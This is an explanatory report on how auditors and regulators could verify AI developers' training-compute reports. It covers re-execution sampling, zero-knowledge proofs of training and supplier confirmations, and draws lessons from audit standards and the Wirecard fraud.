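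In 2021, Jia and colleagues published a version of this called Proof-of-Learning, in which the trainer logs saved models and the data used between them, and a verifier repeats part of the logged training. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit applied similar ideas to regulating large training runs, with the chips themselves keeping the logs. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a chip under this proposal would occasionally save its part of the model's weights, or a hash of it, ideally signed by the chip. The developer would later have to produce a training history that leads to these snapshots. The survey rates the feasibility of such logging as medium, with a horizon of one to five years.

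These snapshots could help auditors check completeness, because chips would take them however the developer had labelled the job. If a server labelled "research" held a changing copy of the declared model, the developer would have to explain why.

Nguyen and colleagues recently tested sampling and re-execution on models with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, re-running ten random segments of 50 training steps from each training run. When a trainer had fabricated 10% of the run, 31–49% of the false runs passed, depending on the type of model. At 30% fabricated, 2–4% passed, and at 50% none did. These results roughly match the discovery-sampling formula, which predicts 35%, 3% and 0.1%. By the same formula, an auditor would need to re-run 29 segments for a 95% chance of catching a run that is 10% fabricated.

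The experiment also shows that small departures from the design weaken the guarantee. One false run passed because the only suspect segment in its sample was 70% genuine and the verifier's tolerance for rounding differences was loose. The design would also let a trainer see the draws for each part during the run, so it could stop training after the tenth draw without risk of detection. The formula holds only if the trainer commits the whole run before seeing any draws. The researchers have not yet built the commitment system.

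*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, including Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. It considered a customer who pays another company to adapt an existing model and wants to check that the company did the work. A committee repeats randomly chosen intervals of the training and compares gradients, the adjustments that training calculates for each parameter. The researchers first ran the same training on ten kinds of GPU to learn how much honest results vary. Their method caught every attack they tried of four common types, such as skipping data. Another attack, designed to stay within the method's tolerance, failed to change the model's behaviour as intended. Checking added 14.3% to the computation.

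The method also wrongly rejected some honest intervals when the researchers reused a tolerance under new conditions, such as different data or a different GPU. The rate was 0.055% on average and 1.1% in the worst case. If errors are independent, an audit of 28 intervals would raise at least one false alarm against an honest developer 1.5% of the time at the average rate and 27% of the time at the worst. A regulator would need an agreed procedure for investigating a mismatch before treating it as fraud.

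### What a replay would cost

A modern training run spreads one model over many servers, so an auditor cannot repeat one server's day of work on its own. All 512 servers in the example would have to run together, which would use a node-day in under three minutes.

If the developer saved its 100-billion-parameter model every three hours, each copy would take 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The 452 copies from the run would take about 90 terabytes, before adding the other data needed to resume training. Repeating 29 of the three-hour segments would take 87 hours on the full cluster, or 6.4% of the machine time of the original run. Saving every three minutes would cut the time to repeat 29 segments to 87 minutes but require 5.4 petabytes of storage. In their experiments, Su and colleagues accept more recomputation in exchange for less storage. They save evidence only every 2,000 steps,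 which reduced storage by a factor of almost 2,000 on Qwen3.

A developer that can train such a model can afford this. But these segments come from the declared run, so repeating them mainly tests existence. An auditor looking for omissions would have to repeat samples of the research and inference work, which is much more varied and may use thousands of different programs.

### How a developer could cheat a replay

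Baker and colleagues describe several attacks on re-execution. In one, a developer joins records from different training runs and presents them as a single run. Only the joins would look wrong, and a random sample would probably miss them because there are so few. The better defence is a quick test of every segment, such as checking that each starts where the previous one ended. Standard audit practice is also to test every item when the test takes almost no effort.

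Malicious code is harder to deal with. A program presented as training code could instead copy in weights that the developer prepared earlier and hid in the data. Replaying the program would give the expected result every time.

For the 71,065 node-days, the most important attack is overstating the machine time used by innocent work. A developer could record 40 node-days for a research job that took ten and use the other 30 for training. The job would pass a replay that checked only its output. If the auditor also timed the job, the developer could submit a version padded with useless calculations that it never ran. A developer could also claim to have run the same job several times, or answer inference requests with a method that uses less compute than the one it declared. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for duplicate jobs, checking the code for unused calculations and requiring the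 program's intermediate results to match. They consider the unused calculations the hardest of these to catch.

The auditor therefore has to verify how much computation a job needed as well as what it produced. To check how well a test detects disguised training, a separate team could disguise some known training jobs and count how many the auditor finds. The share found would estimate the recognition rate, which the auditor otherwise has to assume when using the sample-size formula.

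### Cryptographic proofs of training

Re-execution gives whoever repeats the work access to the model and data. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this by showing mathematically that a computation took place as described, without revealing the inputs to those who check it. Producing the proof takes far more work than the original computation, but checking it can take milliseconds.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that each training step followed the rules from proofs that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. Proving the score takes little computation because the work does not depend on the number of training steps. However, this proof cannot be used to check training compute, because a model could reach the same score after much more training than the developer reported.

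Proving individual steps is slow. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which trains a small add-on to a fixed model, one step on 2,048 tokens took about 17 seconds to prove in one setting. At that rate, a single machine would need about 3,500 years to cover the 13.3 trillion tokens of the example run, and proving a full update of a large model would be slower. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for models of 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, but these times are for a single challenge of 512 tokens.

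*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes sampling so that the developer doesn't have to prove the whole training run. The developer commits to its data, starting weights and model structure before training, and to intermediate results at every step. Devices on the network separately record hashes of the traffic between servers. An auditor then picks random steps and random entries in the results, and the developer proves that those entries are correct. If the auditor samples 4,605 entries, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of all entries is about 10^−20, by the same formula that gave 28 node-days. Each proof could also carry a running total of FLOP and fail if the total exceeded a declared limit.

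The designers estimate that their system would add 2–10% to training costs and that a usable prototype is about 36 months away. They also list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is a proof of backpropagation, the backward pass of training, for a model with at least a million parameters. They write that nobody has demonstrated one. Presumably they mean a proof in the arithmetic that chips use, since they also cite earlier systems that proved training steps in simplified arithmetic. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Many recent models rely on at least one of these.

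In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya prefers re-execution in a sealed facility and treats zero-knowledge proofs as a later option. The draft's principle is to "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". Network taps, which copy the traffic between servers, would record evidence from the whole monitored cluster but give the verifier only hashes. This record could provide a sampling frame that the developer does not control, at least for work that uses more than one server.

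| Work | What it checks | Largest scale | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random segments of a run, by re-execution | About 500,000 parameters | Tested without the commitment system |
| Su and colleagues | Random intervals of post-training, by re-execution | 4-billion-parameter model, with up to about 1 billion trained | Tested |
| *AIBoMGen* | Signed training records | Image and table models | Prototype |
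| *zkLLMPoT* | A 512-token challenge, by zero-knowledge proof | 13 billion parameters | Proving times measured |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Random steps of a full training run, by zero-knowledge proof | None yet | Design |
| Cankaya | Random samples of all work on a cluster | None yet | Working draft |

The largest re-execution test in the table used a model with 4 billion parameters, compared with 100 billion in the worked example, and it repeated the adaptation of an existing model rather than its original training. Scale may be the easier gap to close, since sample sizes barely grow with the size of the run. The tested systems and the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also all start from a declared training run. For the other 71,065 node-days, an auditor needs a test that shows a job was not training. Of the work in the table, only Cankaya's draft is meant to cover everything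 that runs on a cluster.

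## Third-party confirmations

The developer holds most of the records an auditor would sample and may have altered them. Financial auditors face the same problem, so they also question outsiders such as banks and customers.

ISA 505, the international standard on this method, defines an external confirmation as a third party's written answer, on paper or in electronic form, sent directly to the auditor. A bank statement that the company hands over is weaker evidence because a manager could have changed it first.

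### What the standards require

The American rules are in the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), which applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. Confirmations can support several assertions under this standard. For example, an auditor can ask a bank about a deposit to test existence, or ask a lender how much the company owes to test completeness.

The standard is strictest about cash that third parties hold and money that customers owe. If either is a significant part of the accounts, the auditor must confirm it or look directly at the third party's own records. When it adopted the standard, the PCAOB (2023) gave the example of read-only access to a bank's secure website, with login details that the bank itself gives the auditor. The PCAOB considers this at least as persuasive as a confirmation because the auditor sees the information first-hand.

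If the auditor knows from experience that customers rarely reply, the auditor may check what they owe indirectly, using documents that the company received from outsiders. The rule for cash has no such exception, even when the auditor judges the risk to be low. Some commenters objected to this, but the PCAOB kept the rule. The auditor can still choose which cash accounts to confirm, such as those with large balances or those the company opened or closed during the year.

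ISA 505 does not require confirmations for any particular account. The IAASB considered such a requirement in a revision it began in December 2005, when experience suggested that confirmations were not always as reliable as people expected.

A regulator could adapt the American rule by requiring auditors to confirm, or view directly, every large block of machine time that a developer rents. Machines that the developer owns are more like cash in a company's own safe, which the auditor has to count in person.

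### From request to reply

The auditor has to control the whole exchange. Under the Australian version of the international rules, issued by the standard-setter AUASB, the auditor must decide what to ask and whom, check the address, and send the request and any reminders.

The auditor needs to ask someone who knows the answer, and to consider whether that person has a reason to mislead. At a cloud company, a salesperson may know what the contract promised, while the billing department knows how many servers the customer had each day. If there is no suitable person to ask, the PCAOB requires the auditor to test the item another way.

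The developer can supply a list of contacts at its suppliers, but the auditor should check it against sources that the developer does not control, because a dishonest developer could invent an email address and answer the confirmation request itself. For example, the auditor could look up a supplier in a company register, find its main telephone number and ask the switchboard for the billing department.

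A supplier will usually want the developer's permission before it discloses anything, so the developer signs an authorisation. The auditor still sends the request itself, and the supplier replies directly to the auditor. If the supplier sends its answer to the developer by mistake, the auditor has to ask for it again. An answer given only by telephone does not count as a reply.

The auditor then considers whether the reply is genuine. The PCAOB lists warning signs, such as a reply that comes from a different address, has no signature, or doesn't include the original request. ICAEW's *External confirmations in an ISA audit*, guidance from an English accountancy body, adds that it may be hard to establish who sent an email or what authority they had. Encryption and digital signatures can help.

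Auditors can send confirmation requests and receive replies through an online platform. They must first learn how the platform prevents anyone from intercepting or changing messages, and find out whether those controls work. They must also check whether the client could override the controls, perhaps because it owns part of the platform. If the client could, the PCAOB does not allow the auditor to use the platform.

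Auditors call a difference between the reply and the company's figure an exception. Suppose the developer's records show 100,000 node-days and its cloud provider reports 104,000. The extra 4,000 node-days could have produced 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than half the distance to the threshold. The explanation may be innocent, for example if the provider billed for servers while they were out of service. The auditor should check the provider's outage log for evidence of this, because accepting the developer's explanation alone would mean relying on the developer's word again. Even an innocent exception may show that the developer's controls over its records are weak.

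If the third party does not reply, the auditor sends a reminder and then turns to other evidence. For a bank account, the auditor might view the balance on the bank's website. For rented machines, the auditor could ask the provider for a separate auditor login to the usage records, or match the provider's invoices to payments from the developer's bank account. Opening the usage page on the developer's computer would be less reliable, since the developer could have prepared what the auditor sees.

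If management refuses to let the auditor write to a third party, ISA 505 requires the auditor to ask why, look for evidence that the reason is valid, consider whether the refusal suggests fraud, and carry out other tests. For example, management might cite a strict confidentiality clause in a cloud contract, but the auditor can read the clause and ask both sides to waive it. An unreasonable refusal has the same consequences as withholding any other evidence.

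### Positive, negative and blank forms

A positive request states a figure and asks the recipient to reply saying whether it is right. A negative request also states a figure but asks for a reply only if the recipient disagrees. A blank form leaves the figure out and asks the recipient to supply it.

Negative requests are the cheapest, because the auditor treats silence as agreement. But a recipient may also be silent because they threw the letter away, so the PCAOB does not accept negative requests as sufficient evidence on their own. They can support other tests when the risk is low and the population consists of many small, similar items.

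The international standard is slightly more permissive. It allows auditors to rely on negative requests alone if the risk is low, the company's controls work, the balances are small and similar, the auditor expects very few errors, and there is no reason to think recipients will ignore the letter. ICAEW gives the example of checking whether a bank has understated its retail customers' deposits. CPA Ireland (2024) reported that Ireland's revised edition of the standard prohibits negative requests.

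Reported compute does not meet the conditions for negative confirmation requests, because a developer rents from a few large suppliers rather than thousands of small ones, and the risk of misstatement is high near a legal threshold.

Blank confirmation forms take more effort to answer, so fewer people return them. Their advantage is that recipients can't just sign them. They have to look up the figure or guess, and a guess is unlikely to match the books.

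### How well confirmations work

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers tested confirmations by sending customers deliberately wrong figures. Yeary (1975), in *An Empirical Study of Nonsampling Errors in the Confirmation of Accounts Receivable*, used the customers of a men's clothing store in Oklahoma, who owed about $73 on average. He sent 412 requests in the name of a local accounting firm. Two-thirds showed a balance that was 5% or 20% too high or too low.

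| Request | Number sent | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No usable reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, correct balance | 70 | 81% | 0% | 19% |
| Positive, wrong balance | 136 | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| Negative, wrong balance | 136 | 19% | 1% | 80% |
| Blank | 70 | 54% | 11% | 34% |

Nearly a third of the customers who received a wrong balance on a positive form confirmed it. Customers corrected the balance 54% of the time when it was off by 20%, but only 39% of the time when it was off by 5%. Whether the balance was too high or too low made little difference.

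Reminders produced more replies, but those replies were less reliable. When Yeary asked customers to confirm a wrong balance, 29% of those who answered the first request confirmed it, compared with 63% of those who answered only after a reminder. An auditor who repeatedly asks a supplier for a signature may therefore get one from someone who hasn't checked the figure.

The blank forms look only slightly better than the positive ones in the table, but customers' errors on them are less harmful. When a customer wrongly confirms a false balance, the auditor sees no discrepancy, whereas a wrong amount on a blank form creates an exception that the auditor investigates. If the store's books had been wrong, nearly all the 46 customers who wrote in an amount would have exposed a difference. That is about 66% of the blank forms, compared with 46% of the positive ones. Yeary recommended blank forms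 for companies with weak controls or where the auditor suspects significant errors.

He also summarised earlier experiments. Davis, Neter and Palmer (1967) put a wrong code number on bank customers' statements. Sauls (1969) overstated what borrowers owed a bank. Hubbard and Bullington (1972) misstated the accounts of a petroleum distributor's customers, and Warren (1973) misstated those of a university credit union's members.

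| Experiment | Seeded error | Reported on positive requests | Reported on negative requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis, Neter and Palmer | Wrong code number | 59% | 44% |
| Sauls | Loan overstated by about 10% | 43% | Not tested |
| Hubbard and Bullington | Balance wrong by about 2–6% | 45–51% | 35–44% |
| Warren | Balance wrong by 5% or 10% | 29% | 17% |
| Yeary | Balance wrong by 5% or 20% | 46% | 19% |

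The rates vary, but in every experiment many errors went unreported. Some of the samples were small, and Sauls's 43% comes from only 30 requests. Hubbard and Bullington had replies sent to the company instead of an auditor, which may have affected how customers behaved. Warren found that people more often reported mistakes that went against them, but Yeary did not.

Auditors should not apply these rates directly to cloud companies, because most recipients were individuals with small debts, and many may have kept no records. A cloud company has a billing system and trained staff, so it should be able to answer more accurately. But Hubbard and Bullington found that commercial customers replied less often than households. The experiments also did not test recipients who wanted to deceive the auditor, which happened at Wirecard, a German payments company.

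Maynes (1968), another study in Yeary's summary, asked credit union members to report their own balances. Of those asked to check their records first, 85% gave a savings figure within 1% of the truth, compared with 49% of those asked not to check. This result should carry over to any recipient of a confirmation request, so a request to a supplier should ask for figures from named records.

### What suppliers could confirm about compute

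A developer has several kinds of supplier, and each knows something different about its machines.

| Supplier | What it could confirm | Assertion this supports | What it would not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Servers available each day, accelerator model, network layout | Existence of the machine time, and completeness for that provider | Usually, which model the work benefited |
| Data-centre landlord | Space and electrical capacity on lease, and the dates | Completeness of the list of sites | Which machines stood there and what they did |
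| Chip seller | Number and model of accelerators, delivery dates and addresses | Existence and completeness of the fleet | Later resale, or purchases from someone else |
| Electricity supplier | Consumption at each site, by hour or day | Completeness of the machine time, especially time labelled idle | Whether busy machines were training a model |

The cloud provider's confirmation is the most useful of these. If it confirms that the developer in the example had 1,000 servers for 100 days, or 100,000 node-days, this sets only an upper bound on training compute, about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

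An upper bound can disprove an exaggerated claim. If the developer told investors that it had trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP on these machines, the provider's reply would show that this was impossible even at 60% utilisation. The reply would not disprove the earlier false claim of 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, because the fleet had enough machine time for it.

Some providers could also help identify the type of work. Erben and colleagues suggest that hardware configuration can indicate this, since a customer that keeps tens of thousands of accelerators on one fast network for long enough is probably training a large model. Data on traffic between servers could make the classification more precise. In the example, the auditor would expect one group of 512 servers on a fast network for about eight weeks. If the provider reported a second group of 400 for most of the same period, the auditor would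 ask why "research" needed it. The auditor should request the network records themselves, because a provider's opinion that the work "looked like inference" would be much harder to test.

A landlord's answer can help show whether a developer could have more servers than it reports. Suppose the developer reports 1,000 servers, each needing 10 kilowatts including cooling, for a total of 10 megawatts. If the landlord confirms a lease for 15 megawatts, the site has enough power for another 500 servers. The developer may have leased the extra capacity for growth, but the difference gives the auditor a reason to visit the site.

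Chip sellers can confirm deliveries to an address missing from the developer's inventory. Their records are most useful when the developer buys directly from them. But many accelerators reach users inside complete servers from another manufacturer, so the auditor may have to trace the chips through several companies.

An auditor can use electricity records to detect training that the developer recorded as idle time. At 10 kilowatts per server, the fleet would use 24 gigawatt-hours over the 100 days. If an idle server draws 3 kilowatts and the developer recorded 7,234 node-days of training as idle, actual electricity use would be about 1.2 gigawatt-hours, or 5%, higher than the developer's records imply. An auditor with daily readings for each building might notice this. The readings would help little if the developer had labelled the training "research", because research can use just as much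 power. If the landlord pays the bill for several tenants, the electricity supplier may not know the developer's share.

### A blank-form request

For the developer in the example, the auditor could send its cloud provider the following request:

To check a developer's compute report, the auditor writes to the head of billing at a compute provider and encloses a letter from the developer authorising the provider to answer. The auditor asks which accounts the developer or any company in its group held during a stated period, such as 1 March to 8 June 2026, including accounts in other names that the developer paid for or had the right to use. For each account, the auditor asks how many accelerator servers it had each day and which accelerator model they contained. The auditor also asks how many of these servers were out of service, the largest number on a single high-speed network, and the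 dates for both. Other questions cover machine time supplied free of charge, in exchange for shares, or under an agreement separate from the main contract, and whether the provider's group owns any part of the developer or the developer any part of that group. The provider is asked to take its figures from its own billing and monitoring records, identify the records it used, and say whether the auditor can have read-only access to them. The person replying signs the reply, states their position, attaches a copy of the request, and sends it only to the auditor.

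The auditor leaves the developer's figure of 100,000 node-days out of the request so that the provider cannot simply agree with it. The auditor also requests machine time for each day, because a total for the whole period could match by coincidence. A daily record would let the auditor see whether the 512 servers were available throughout the declared run.

The question about free capacity and separate agreements adapts an idea from cash audits. The PCAOB tells auditors confirming deposits with a bank to consider asking about loans and guarantees too, and to consider confirming side agreements when a transaction is especially risky. A compute auditor has a similar reason to ask, because free machine time would leave no payment in the developer's accounts.

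The auditor should not ask the provider to confirm the total of 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP. A provider that rents out servers does not normally know the utilisation of each training job or which jobs the counting rules include. If it confirmed the total anyway, it would probably be repeating what the developer had told it.

### Suppliers the developer does not name

Suppose the developer also rented 512 servers from a second provider for 16 days and used them for a later phase of training. At 40% utilisation, these 8,192 node-days would add about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP and take the model over the threshold. The developer names only the first provider, so the auditor never writes to the second. The first provider answers every question honestly, and its reply matches the developer's records exactly.

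The developer writes the list of suppliers, so an auditor who wrote to everyone on it would still miss any supplier left off. When auditors look for unrecorded debts, they also write to suppliers that the books show as owed little or nothing, because a supplier whose bill was never recorded can show a zero balance.

An auditor checking reported compute needs a list of suppliers to contact that doesn't depend on the developer's own list. If the auditor can see all the developer's bank accounts, the payments would show most cloud companies, landlords and electricity suppliers. Contracts and board minutes may mention others. The auditor would still miss free machine time and bills that an affiliate paid.

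The auditor could also write to every large cloud company and ask whether it supplied the developer at all. This may be practical, since Erben and colleagues note that relatively few actors have clusters big enough for a training run above the EU threshold. The developer would have to authorise all of them to answer, including those it says it never used. An honest developer would lose little by agreeing, so a refusal would be a reason to investigate further.

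Regulators have sources that auditors lack. Erben and colleagues describe rules under which cloud companies would identify their large customers and those customers' ultimate owners, which could reveal compute rented in a subsidiary's name. Chip sellers could report large sales, helping regulators map who owns which clusters. But Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so EU law may not reach their operators. They suggest a voluntary alternative in which developers ask their cloud companies for data as proof of compliance. An audit confirmation could work the same way if the supplier sent the data directly to the auditor.

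Baker and colleagues distinguish between checking that known data centres account for all their work and checking that no hidden ones exist. To find hidden sites, they list information from data-centre suppliers, inspections, satellite images and financial audits. They treat these as supplements because they consider them less robust than their main methods. If an auditor obtained confirmations from several kinds of supplier, concealment would be harder because the developer would have to hide the machines, the building and the power, but the confirmations would not prove that nothing is missing.

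### How much a clean reply is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks a compute report has a 10% chance of being materially misstated. The auditor writes to a supplier, whose reply will either agree with the developer's records (a clean reply) or differ from them. If the report is true, the reply is clean 95% of the time and differs for clerical reasons the other 5%. These probabilities are invented.

Among 1,000 such reports, 900 would be true and 100 false. The true ones would receive 855 clean replies. The value of a clean reply then depends on how many of the false reports also receive one:

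| Chance that a false report gets a clean reply | Clean replies to 100 false reports | Chance of misstatement after a clean reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 10 ÷ 865 = 1.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 50 ÷ 905 = 5.5% |
| 90% | 90 | 90 ÷ 945 = 9.5% |
| 95% | 95 | 95 ÷ 950 = 10% |

The 10% case might describe a provider with good records and no ties to the developer, and the 90% case one in the same corporate group, whose staff take instructions from the same managers. A clean reply from the second provider barely changes the auditor's view, even if the letter is identical to the first provider's. Cloud companies that have invested in a developer, or depend on it for much of their revenue, fall between these extremes, and the auditor has to judge how far such ties would affect their answers.

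An exception, meaning a reply that differs from the developer's records, is also more informative when the supplier is independent. It would raise the chance of misstatement from 10% to about 67% in the 10% case, but to only about 18% in the 90% case.

In the 10% case, a second clean reply from an equally reliable supplier with separate records would lower the chance of misstatement from 1.2% to about 0.12%. A reply from a supplier that copied its figures from the first would not lower it at all.

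Yeary's results can replace the invented rates for a rough comparison. Customers in his study confirmed 81% of the correct balances and 31% of the wrong ones. If the chance of misstatement again starts at 10%, a clean reply to a positive request would lower it to about 4%, and no reply would raise it to about 12%. Silence after a negative request would lower it only to about 8%, even if every customer with a correct balance stayed silent.

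Confirmation from an independent supplier helps only if the supplier can see the misstatement. A cloud provider with no ties to the developer will confirm 100,000 node-days whether or not the developer relabelled some of them. If an auditor starts with a 10% chance that the developer did so, a clean reply leaves it at 10%. Suppose instead that the 10% is split evenly between missing machine time, which the provider would reveal 90% of the time, and false labels, which it cannot see. A clean reply would then lower the overall chance of misstatement to about 5.8%, and false labels would account for about nine-tenths of the remaining risk.

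## Wirecard and other cases of false confirmations

A supplier can only confirm what it sees, but some auditors have had the worse problem of receiving false confirmations. This happened for years at Wirecard, a Munich payments company in the DAX, Germany's main share index. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist.

### The business in Asia

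Wirecard processed card payments for shops and websites. It said three partner companies processed payments in Asia for customers it had referred to them. The partners were Senjo in Singapore, Al Alam in Dubai and Payeasy in the Philippines, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP* (2026), a news agency report on the criminal trial. On paper, this third-party business brought in half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profit, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*.

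KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020) explains how the money was supposed to move. Merchants paid a fee on their card payments. Wirecard recorded the whole fee as revenue and the partner's commission as a cost, so the partner owed Wirecard the difference. Wirecard had also promised to cover the partners' losses, such as those from reversed payments. As security, it kept cash in escrow accounts managed by a trustee, and the partners settled most of their debts by paying into those accounts.

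Wirecard could therefore report large profits without the cash ever reaching its own bank accounts. An invented sale normally leaves an unpaid debt, but here the trustee's accounts appeared to show that it had been paid. For 2016 to 2018, KPMG found records of about €1 billion paid into the escrow accounts and €85 million paid into accounts at Wirecard's own bank. It could trace only the €85 million, about 8% of the total, to bank statements.

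### The evidence EY accepted

EY audited Wirecard for almost a decade and gave it clean opinions. According to Fintech Nexus, summarising a Financial Times report, EY relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard itself. The evidence KPMG later saw included the partners' account statements, the partners' letters confirming their debts, and the trustee's letters confirming the cash.

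The trustee's letters were formally external confirmations, because a third party was stating a balance to the auditor. But the trustee was only a customer of OCBC, the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money. OCBC could have told the auditor, EY, whether the accounts existed and how much they held. EY has faced criticism for not asking OCBC, according to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023).

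Each letter gave only a closing balance. KPMG found that Wirecard did not track individual payments into the escrow accounts. Every quarter, Wirecard took the new balance from the trustee's letter and booked the change as a single sum. KPMG found no differences between the books and the letters, as would be expected when the book balances were copied from the letters.

The same could happen with compute. If a developer fills in its machine-time records from a supplier's monthly summary, and the supplier then confirms the total, the match is no evidence that the total is correct, because both figures come from the supplier. Before comparing the developer's record with the supplier's reply, an auditor should ask how the developer made that record.

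The trustee nearly exposed the fraud in March 2016. According to the Irish Times article, people in Singapore, Dubai and Munich had failed to coordinate, and Wirecard's managers scrambled to explain a statement he had made. He then contradicted that statement by confirming to EY that he held the cash. When one person gives conflicting answers, an auditor needs to ask someone else, and the obvious choice here was the bank.

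The German parliament later appointed the auditor Martin Wambach to examine EY's work. Wambach (2021) examined, among other subjects, a March 2016 memorandum on the third-party business. A person familiar with his findings told Bloomberg that EY's documents were not very reliable because they came from Wirecard's own statements rather than from neutral third parties such as banks (Going Concern's *German Investigator Can Confidently Prove EY Was Unbelievably Bad At Auditing Wirecard*).

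Wirecard's insolvency administrator had attached to one of his reports a 2016 balance confirmation with recognisably manipulated signatures. According to a Bundestag document, the parliamentary committee also asked whether EY had held an electronic copy that would have revealed the manipulation.

### KPMG's special investigation

In 2019 the Financial Times carried out something close to a confirmation exercise when it tried to contact 34 businesses that Wirecard's internal records listed as customers of one partner. Eight had shut down by the time the records showed sales to them, and another 15 said they had never heard of the partner. Wirecard replied that the names were only labels for groups of customers. KPMG later asked which customers the labels covered from 2016 to 2018, but never received a list.

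Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG in October 2019 to investigate the newspaper's allegations. In the same quarter, the trustee ended its contract and stopped answering Wirecard's inquiries. On the old trustee's recommendation, Wirecard appointed a law firm to replace it. KPMG saw no evidence that Wirecard had checked the reliability of either trustee. The money had supposedly moved to two new banks. KPMG's *Bericht über die unabhängige Sonderuntersuchung* (2020), the German original of the report, places them in the Philippines.

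KPMG received copies of statements for accounts in the new trustee's name, but the statements did not mention Wirecard. On 4 March 2020 KPMG staff visited the banks, and a branch employee at one bank told them that the money was there for Wirecard. EY then received written confirmations from both banks, dated 16 and 17 March, which named Wirecard companies as the owners of the money.

KPMG still would not accept the balances because it wanted each bank to reply to it directly, from the neutral office that normally handles such inquiries. Those replies had not arrived when KPMG finished its report, so it did not vouch for the March confirmations. KPMG attributed the delay to the coronavirus.

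KPMG also noticed that one bank had confirmed €1,000 less in each of two accounts than the statements implied. KPMG was told that the trustee had paid in €1,000 of its own to open each account, and that the bank had confirmed only Wirecard's share. An auditor should check such an explanation with the bank's central office, even when it is plausible and the discrepancy is trivial next to the sums involved, as here, because a forger can also invent a reason for a discrepancy.

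KPMG also compared more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019 with the partners' own statements for the month, and the totals differed by at most 0.017%. Yet in September 2026 the presiding judge in the criminal trial said that the court had found no indications that the third-party business was real, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). If it was not real, the records and statements matched almost exactly even though the payments never happened. A compute auditor should likewise expect the figures in a forged scheduler log to add up. KPMG's planned next step, asking a sample of merchants to confirm their transactions, would have been harder for a forger to prepare for.

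KPMG concluded that it could neither confirm that the revenues for 2016 to 2018 existed nor say that they did not, which an auditor would call a disclaimer. Wirecard (2020) announced on 28 April that the investigation had found no incriminating evidence of balance sheet forgery. Five days later, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) described the revenues as verified to the standard of an annual audit, and listed confirmations from the partners and trustees among the evidence. A regulator should therefore get a compute auditor's full conclusion directly from the auditor rather than rely on the developer's summary.

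### The banks' answers

When EY asked the two banks, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands (BPI), about the claims, they said the documents were spurious, according to Philippine News Agency's *Probe shows no Wirecard funds in PH banks*. Both banks said publicly that Wirecard was not a client.

On 18 June 2020 Wirecard announced that EY could not obtain sufficient evidence for the €1.9 billion, and EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts. Four days later, according to BTW Media, Wirecard's board said the money probably did not exist. The company filed for insolvency on 25 June.

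Bank employees seem to have been involved in producing the false documents. BDO said the document about its supposed Wirecard account carried forged signatures of its officers. The governor of the Philippine central bank, quoting BDO's report, said one of the bank's marketing officers had "fabricated a bank certificate in favor of EY Germany", according to Villanueva's *BSP probes involvement of PH banks in alleged fraud* (2020). These statements could both be true if the officer forged colleagues' signatures. BPI dismissed a junior officer for allegedly issuing a fraudulent document, according to The Philippine Star's *Banks tighten processes amid Wirecard scandal* (2020).

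Contact with the real institution may therefore not be enough. An auditor can visit the right branch of the right bank and still speak to somebody who is part of the fraud. BPI identified the document attributed to it as false after EY asked the bank to check it. With little extra work, auditors could send an important reply back to the institution's head office and ask whether it is genuine.

The central bank could also check for the money across the whole Philippine banking system, which neither bank could do alone. It said in July 2020 that the available evidence showed the money had never entered that system, where unusually large transfers trigger a warning (BusinessWorld's *System checks show Wirecard money did not enter PHL*). No authority has a comparable view of machine time across all cloud companies.

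### What courts and regulators have decided

Nobody involved in the criminal trial disputes that a huge fraud took place at Wirecard, but they disagree about who committed it and whether any of the third-party business was real.

| Question | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Did the accounts overstate Wirecard's assets? | Yes, for 2017 and 2018, according to the Munich Regional Court |
| Were the Philippine bank documents false? | Both banks say so, but the Munich court did not need to decide |
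| Did the third-party business exist? | The administrator thinks probably not, and the presiding judge in the criminal trial sees no indication of it, but there is no verdict |
| Did the former chief executive take part in the fraud? | Prosecutors say so, he denies it, and there is no verdict |
| Did EY's audits fall short? | Germany's audit regulator imposed sanctions but did not decide whether EY acted with intent or negligence |

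The Munich court declared Wirecard's 2017 and 2018 accounts void in 2022 because, according to BTW Media, they materially overstated assets. The court did not have to decide who had forged what, because the accounts were wrong regardless. A compute auditor can likewise call a report misstated without deciding who caused the error.

Germany's audit regulator, APAS, reached its decision on Wirecard's auditor on 31 March 2023 (Crowdfund Insider's *EY, the Firm that Mishandled the Wirecard Audit, Banned in Germany* (2023)). It fined the firm €500,000, barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, and sanctioned five individual auditors. APAS did not name the firm, but Reuters' *EY fined, banned from some audits in Germany over Wirecard scandal* (2023) identified it as EY from Wirecard's annual reports. German law requires APAS to keep its proceedings and their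 results secret, according to a Bundestag paper. APAS left open the question of intent or negligence, which could affect EY's civil and criminal liability, according to people familiar with the ruling cited in The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023).

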